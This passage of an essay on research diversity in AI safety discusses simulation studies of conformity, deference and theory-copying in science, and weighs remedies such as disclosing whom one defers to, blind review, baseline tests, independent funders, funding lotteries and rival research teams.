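Conformity also hid disagreement. When k was 1, everybody used the same method in 99 per cent of runs, but everybody believed in that method in only about 16 per cent of runs. Counting who works on what would therefore make such a field look far more united than it is.

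A prominent person can also break a bad consensus. In the early 1720s, English doctors resisted variolation, which gave people a mild case of smallpox to protect them from a severe one. The surgeon Charles Maitland had overseen the procedure in Turkey and knew it worked, but hesitated to perform it in front of his colleagues. After Princess Caroline had two of her daughters variolated in 1722, the practice spread quickly among the nobility. Weatherall and O'Connor cite the case as a likely example of conformity, though they acknowledge nobody can be sure of the doctors' motives.

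Researchers may also copy work because it seems successful, whoever did it. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations, each with 20 to 200 simulated researchers who gathered data and built theories in the form of small neural networks. These researchers had no reputations, so fame played no part. They could replace parts of their own theory with parts of someone else's, and they judged theories by how well they fitted the data already collected. Louis and Dubova could also check the theories against the whole simulated world.

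Theories almost always looked better to the researchers than they were, especially when the world was complicated. A strong preference for copying apparently successful theories improved the worst theories but made the best ones worse:

| Typical error (lower is better) | No preference for apparent success | Strong preference |
|---|---|---|
| Worst quarter of theories | 168 | 114 |
| Best quarter of theories | 68 | 88 |

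Researchers with a strong preference quickly dropped bad theories, but their theories became so similar that they seldom found anything better. When Louis and Dubova used a computer to find the habits that would make theories look as good as possible, the result was strong copying every time.

Whether a safety field should accept this trade depends on who will use its theories. If every AI company can adopt the best alignment method anyone finds, the best theories matter most, and the field should tolerate some bad ones. If each company relies on its own researchers, the worst theories may matter more, because one company's failure could harm everyone.

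### Keeping rival theories in one head

A field can have variety even if its members don't each back a different approach, because one person can consider several. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026), some simulated researchers hold several theories at once. They keep a set of predictions for each theory and separately track how much they support it, raising their support when it predicts a new observation better than its rivals. Others have only one set of predictions, which they adjust as evidence comes in.

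The simulations use two old theories of combustion. A burned solid should get lighter according to the phlogiston theory and heavier according to the oxygen theory. When Hallgren and colleagues changed the evidence to favour oxygen, the simulated researchers with two theories were uncertain for a while and then switched to the oxygen theory. Those with one set of predictions adjusted their numbers, but nothing showed that their explanation had changed.

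In another test, eight researchers measured the weight of the solid and eight measured only the gas. Oxygen was again the right theory. When the groups shared what each theory predicted but not which one they preferred, the gas group settled on phlogiston. When they also shared their preferences, both groups settled on oxygen.

This counts in favour of epistemic deference. The gas group did better by taking account of the other group's beliefs, because the other group had seen something it had not. Similarly, an alignment theorist might reasonably defer to someone who has spent years running experiments on large models. Deference would be harder to justify if that person had read the same papers as the theorist and merely reached a more confident conclusion. The simulation is also easier than real research because somebody has already thought of the right theory and everyone knows about it.

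### Which conditions a young safety field meets

Alignment meets the most important condition of Zollman's model because most of the evidence about an approach comes from people who work on it. If everyone leaves agent foundations, for example, hardly anybody will find out whether it could have worked. Rosenstock and colleagues found that variety helps most when it is hard to tell a good approach from a bad one, and this is very hard in alignment because the aim is to control systems that don't exist yet.

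It is less clear whether AI safety meets the condition about size. The field as a whole is no longer small, but topics such as agent foundations and AI control still are. A topic that small could lose all its researchers after one discouraging result, or if one respected person lost interest.

Other parts of alignment meet few of the conditions that favor variety. For example, researchers can measure within weeks whether a method detects harmful requests in today's models, and a clear result is useful to everyone. On such questions, they should share everything and agree quickly. Variety is most worth protecting on questions that no current experiment can settle, such as whether a method will still work on much more capable systems, or whether technical research matters more than persuading governments.

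Variety also delays agreement. In Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations, large ring networks took far longer to agree than complete networks and were hardly more reliable. A field that expects dangerous AI within a few years can't wait that long. Wu and O'Connor (2022) similarly note in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever keeps a field varied can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. So the best remedies keep neglected approaches alive without slowing the spread of results.

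### Remedies that keep the field coordinated

The easiest remedy is for people to say whom they are deferring to. Sam Clarke proposed this in October 2022, in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*. Clarke suspected that people were treating each other's forecasts as independent when nearly all of them came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Instead of saying "median 2040", someone could say that they defer to Ajeya Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most, or that they have no view and don't know whom to trust. Clarke also suggested asking others how they arrived at their forecasts. It would also help if researchers did this when discussing their choice of topics.

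This directly addresses the mistake that Dasaratha and He observed. One commenter on Clarke's post recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told them AI would soon pass a certain threshold, mostly because clever people they knew had said so. The commenter asked some of those people, who had heard it from others, and traced the claim through them to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. Tracing an opinion to its source may therefore show that it comes from one person rather than a dozen, without making it look any less plausible.

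Labelling opinions in this way takes little effort and still lets people follow a leader, but people often don't know when they are deferring. Another commenter pointed out that someone who hears a forecast together with technical reasons may think the reasons convinced them, when in fact they trusted the speaker. The reasons are also selective, since people tend to repeat the arguments for their own view. A third commenter proposed measuring deference by asking people for an estimate, showing them someone else's and then asking again. Nobody seems to have tested whether labels make a group more accurate, though an experiment like Dasaratha and He's could do so by marking which guesses were copies.

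Reviewing papers without the authors' names is also easy and has better evidence to support it, including the experiment with a Nobel laureate's paper. It would make good work by unknown researchers less dependent on a famous co-author, without stopping anyone from coordinating. But its effect on the choice of problems is probably small. Reviewers who admire a leader can still favour the leader's topic, and in a small field they can often guess who wrote a paper, especially if it is already online. Much alignment research appears on forums where nobody reviews it before publication. Hiding names is also a poor fit for large grants, since a good record is evidence that someone can finish a project.

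Routine tests against simple baselines have the strongest case in alignment. They make evidence clearer, and the clearer the evidence, the less it matters who talks to whom. If funders and conferences expected the first paper on any new method to include a comparison like the one Google DeepMind ran on sparse autoencoders, newcomers could judge the method by its results rather than its inventors' enthusiasm. Louis and Dubova's simulations suggest running these tests on data that the method's developers did not collect, because almost any method looks good on the data that shaped it.

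Baseline tests improve coordination by giving researchers a common standard, but they can lead a field to abandon an idea too soon. A new approach often loses to an old one that people have spent years improving. Palmer's study was a test of this kind, and its tool could not detect what he was looking for. A field can guard against this by moving most people, but not all, off an approach after one failed test, and by having a second group repeat the test with different tools. Some valuable work, such as a proof about idealised agents, has no baseline to beat, so a strict rule that all work must beat one would push newcomers towards whatever is easy to measure.

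### Remedies that give up some coordination

Having several independent funders gives an unpopular idea more than one chance. Suppose each of five funders has a 20 per cent chance of supporting a good but unfashionable project. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. If all five follow the same adviser, the chance is still 20 per cent. The number of funders therefore matters less than whether they consult different people. This is relevant to AI safety because the field has relied heavily on Open Philanthropy.

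Having several independent funders also makes it more likely that a dangerous project will be funded. If five funders decide independently and each would mistakenly support a harmful project 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one does so is 41 per cent. This is a serious risk in safety research, where some projects could make AI systems more capable or reveal how to misuse them. Funders can reduce it by sharing warnings about specific dangers but not their opinions of how promising a project is. Deciding separately also means that funders will duplicate some work and applicants will spend more time writing proposals.

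Funding lotteries protect unfashionable topics from reviewers who all have the same taste. Reviewers first reject proposals that are unsound or unsafe, and a random draw decides among the rest. Suppose 100 proposals pass, 80 on a popular approach and 20 on others, and there is money for 20. A panel that ranks the popular approach highest may fund nothing else, while a lottery will fund four of the others on average. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer grants by lottery since 2013. This shows that a public funder can run a lottery, but not that doing so broadens the range of topics.

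A lottery can only draw from the proposals it receives, so if newcomers have already chosen the popular approach because a leader recommended it, most of the winners will be working on it too. A lottery also ignores reviewers' judgement of which acceptable proposals are better, so it makes most sense where that judgement is weakest. In alignment, that might mean using lotteries for small grants for early ideas and ordinary review for projects that need expensive computing. A lottery sacrifices more coordination than the other remedies, because no one can ensure that the winning projects fit together.

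Partly separate research groups come closest to what Zollman simulated. They make it less likely that one run of bad luck will end all work on a good approach. Separation also weakens the pressure to conform across the field, since people mostly care what their immediate colleagues think. But Weatherall and O'Connor found that when conformity was strong, two close-knit groups joined by a single link permanently settled on different methods in 25 to 50 per cent of simulation runs. One member of the mistaken group could see that the other group's method was better, but kept using the worse one because everyone nearby did.

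Groups can avoid many of the drawbacks of variety by sharing data and code freely while choosing their own priorities. A funder could pay two teams to pursue rival approaches for two years, guaranteeing the money even if early results disappoint. The teams would agree at the start on a test that both consider fair, and neither team's leader would advise the other team's newcomers during that time. At the end, both teams would publish their results and say which approach they now favour and why. The funder would then move most of the money to the better approach. The teams would need to set the length of the trial to suit the problem, since two years would be far too short for some theoretical work and too long for a method that the next generation of models might make obsolete.
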